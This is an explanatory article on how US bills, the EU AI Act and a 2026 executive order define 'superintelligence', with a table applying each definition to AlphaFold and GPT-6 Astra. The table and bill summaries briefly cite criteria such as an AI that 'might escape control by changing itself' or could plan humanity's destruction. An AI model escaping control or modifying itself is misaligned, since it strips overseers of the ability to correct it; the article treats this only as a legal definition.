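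These weaknesses matter less if the number only decides who must undergo further checks, as in the EU and in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Sanders and Casar's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 such models by June 2025.

Other drafts don't use the word "superintelligence". The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, lists definitions of terms such as "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses similar terms and counts a model as frontier if its training uses more than $10^{26}$ operations.

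Sanders had tried a cruder method in March 2026 with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Data centre construction is easy to detect, but the bill would delay data centres intended for medical research as well as those intended for superintelligence.

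### The order of 29 September 2026

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump said that the word "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake" and that US documents would say "super" instead. He signed Executive Order 14434 a week later. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order's full text, reports that Trump wanted to improve the technology's image. In a poll at the time, 71% of respondents preferred stricter rules for AI, and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

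The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The first section justifies the new name by what "today's frontier systems" can do, but the third section applies it to everything defined as artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which isn't limited to frontier systems.

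According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, that section covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives set by humans. Spam filters and programs that estimate house prices both fit this description. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows that Trump had already used the same section to define "artificial intelligence" in an order of January 2025, so the later order changed only the name.

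The order has little direct legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. Trump went further in his own remarks, writing on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no punishment.

Agencies began to follow the order within days, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that it was updating its communications. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the government's "Super Intelligence Force" includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On the day of the order, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments concern frontier models.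 The administration therefore used the new term that day for both spam filters and the most powerful models.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition that reflects the abilities described in the first section. He also had to assess whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. By the start of December, there was no public sign that he had submitted a proposal. Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, so he may have met the deadline privately.

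If he defines "Super Intelligence" to mean only advanced systems, agencies will need another word for spam filters because, under the order, they can't use "AI". If his definition still covers spam filters, the term won't reflect the abilities that were supposed to justify it.

On the day of the deadline, Trump complained on social media that the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream had said "artificial intelligence". Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) quotes him as saying that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates what listed companies tell investors but has no authority over how journalists talk.

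The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes what the SEC could do. It could define the term and tell companies that similar words might confuse investors, or its staff could question companies whose filings use the old name. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could then sue, arguing that the First Amendment bars the government from compelling their speech. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details, so Trump's post is the only evidence so far that such a rule is coming.

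A rule would also seem inconsistent with the SEC's earlier work. In 2024, the SEC fined two investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI. If the rule required a company to describe a simple forecasting program as "super intelligence", a filing that complied with the law would give investors who knew the term's older meaning an exaggerated idea of the product.

### Two systems under each definition

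The table applies each definition to AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, and to GPT-6 Astra. Outside estimates put AlphaFold's training at less than $10^{23}$ operations. OpenAI doesn't publish a figure for Astra, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was already about $5 \times 10^{26}$.

| Text | What decides | AlphaFold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | no | no |
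| Hawley-Blumenthal, definition | works autonomously, at least matches humans in most domains and might escape control by changing itself | no | arguable |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, testing | more than $10^{26}$ operations | no | very probably |
| Sanders-Casar, 3 September summary | matches humans in a broad range of domains | no | probably |
| Sanders-Casar, 23 September release | exceeds humans in most domains | no | arguable |
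| Sanders-Casar, precursors | has an ability such as helping to design weapons | possibly | probably |
| Sanders-Casar, pause | more than $10^{25}$ operations | no | almost certainly |
| MIRI's draft, definition | could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | no | no evidence that it could |
| MIRI's draft, training ban | more than $10^{24}$ operations | no | almost certainly |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | more than $10^{25}$ operations | no | almost certainly |
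| US order | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human objectives | yes | yes |

The definitions that require general ability don't cover AlphaFold. The list of precursors might cover it, because knowing a protein's structure can help someone design a toxin. Whether a court would count that as helping to design a weapon depends on how the bill describes the help. Of all these texts, only the US order clearly applies to AlphaFold, and the order has no consequences for anyone who builds or uses the system.

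The answers for Astra vary much more. The Statement and the Sanders-Casar summary of 3 September both call for a ban on superintelligence, but Astra would be legal under the first and probably illegal under the second. Astra's status is clearer under the computing thresholds, although the EU's threshold puts the original GPT-4, a far weaker model, in the same category. Under MIRI's draft, Astra would exceed the training limit without meeting the definition of superintelligence, because the limit is meant to stop developers well before they reach anything that meets the definition.

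### What the new name does to the bills

The order doesn't change the legal meaning of either bill. A court applies the definition in the statute it is interpreting, and the order's definition applies "except where otherwise provided by law". If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar ban, an agency could not make a spam filter illegal by calling it Super Intelligence.

The change damages public argument. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described it as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar replied that experts think superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wants to encourage it. Common Dreams inferred from Trump's remarks that he didn't know the word already had a specific meaning. If so, Trump was promising to support the AI industry, but Casar took him to be promising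 to build something that might kill everyone.

The White House has also used the term "super intelligence" for America.gov, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. People can ask questions about federal services on the website and get answers from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A voter who has used it may wonder why Sanders wants to send people to prison for building superintelligence. Similarly, if pollsters ask whether the government should ban superintelligence, some people will think of Bostrom's machine and others of a chatbot that answers questions about Medicare.

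The order could have legal effects later if Congress adopted Kratsios's definition. Many federal laws and bills define AI by referring to section 9401(3), and the Sanders-Casar summary defines superintelligence as a kind of "artificial intelligence system". If Congress narrowed the section to frontier systems, every law that refers to it would cover fewer systems, including laws about ordinary software. Wiley's lawyers also warn that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards. A company might then have to call the same product AI when dealing with California and SI when dealing with the Pentagon.

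Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The next Congress would be more receptive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, although overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. In a new bill, Sanders and Casar could also decide whether AI need only match people to meet the definition, which people they mean, and whether to keep the term "superintelligence".
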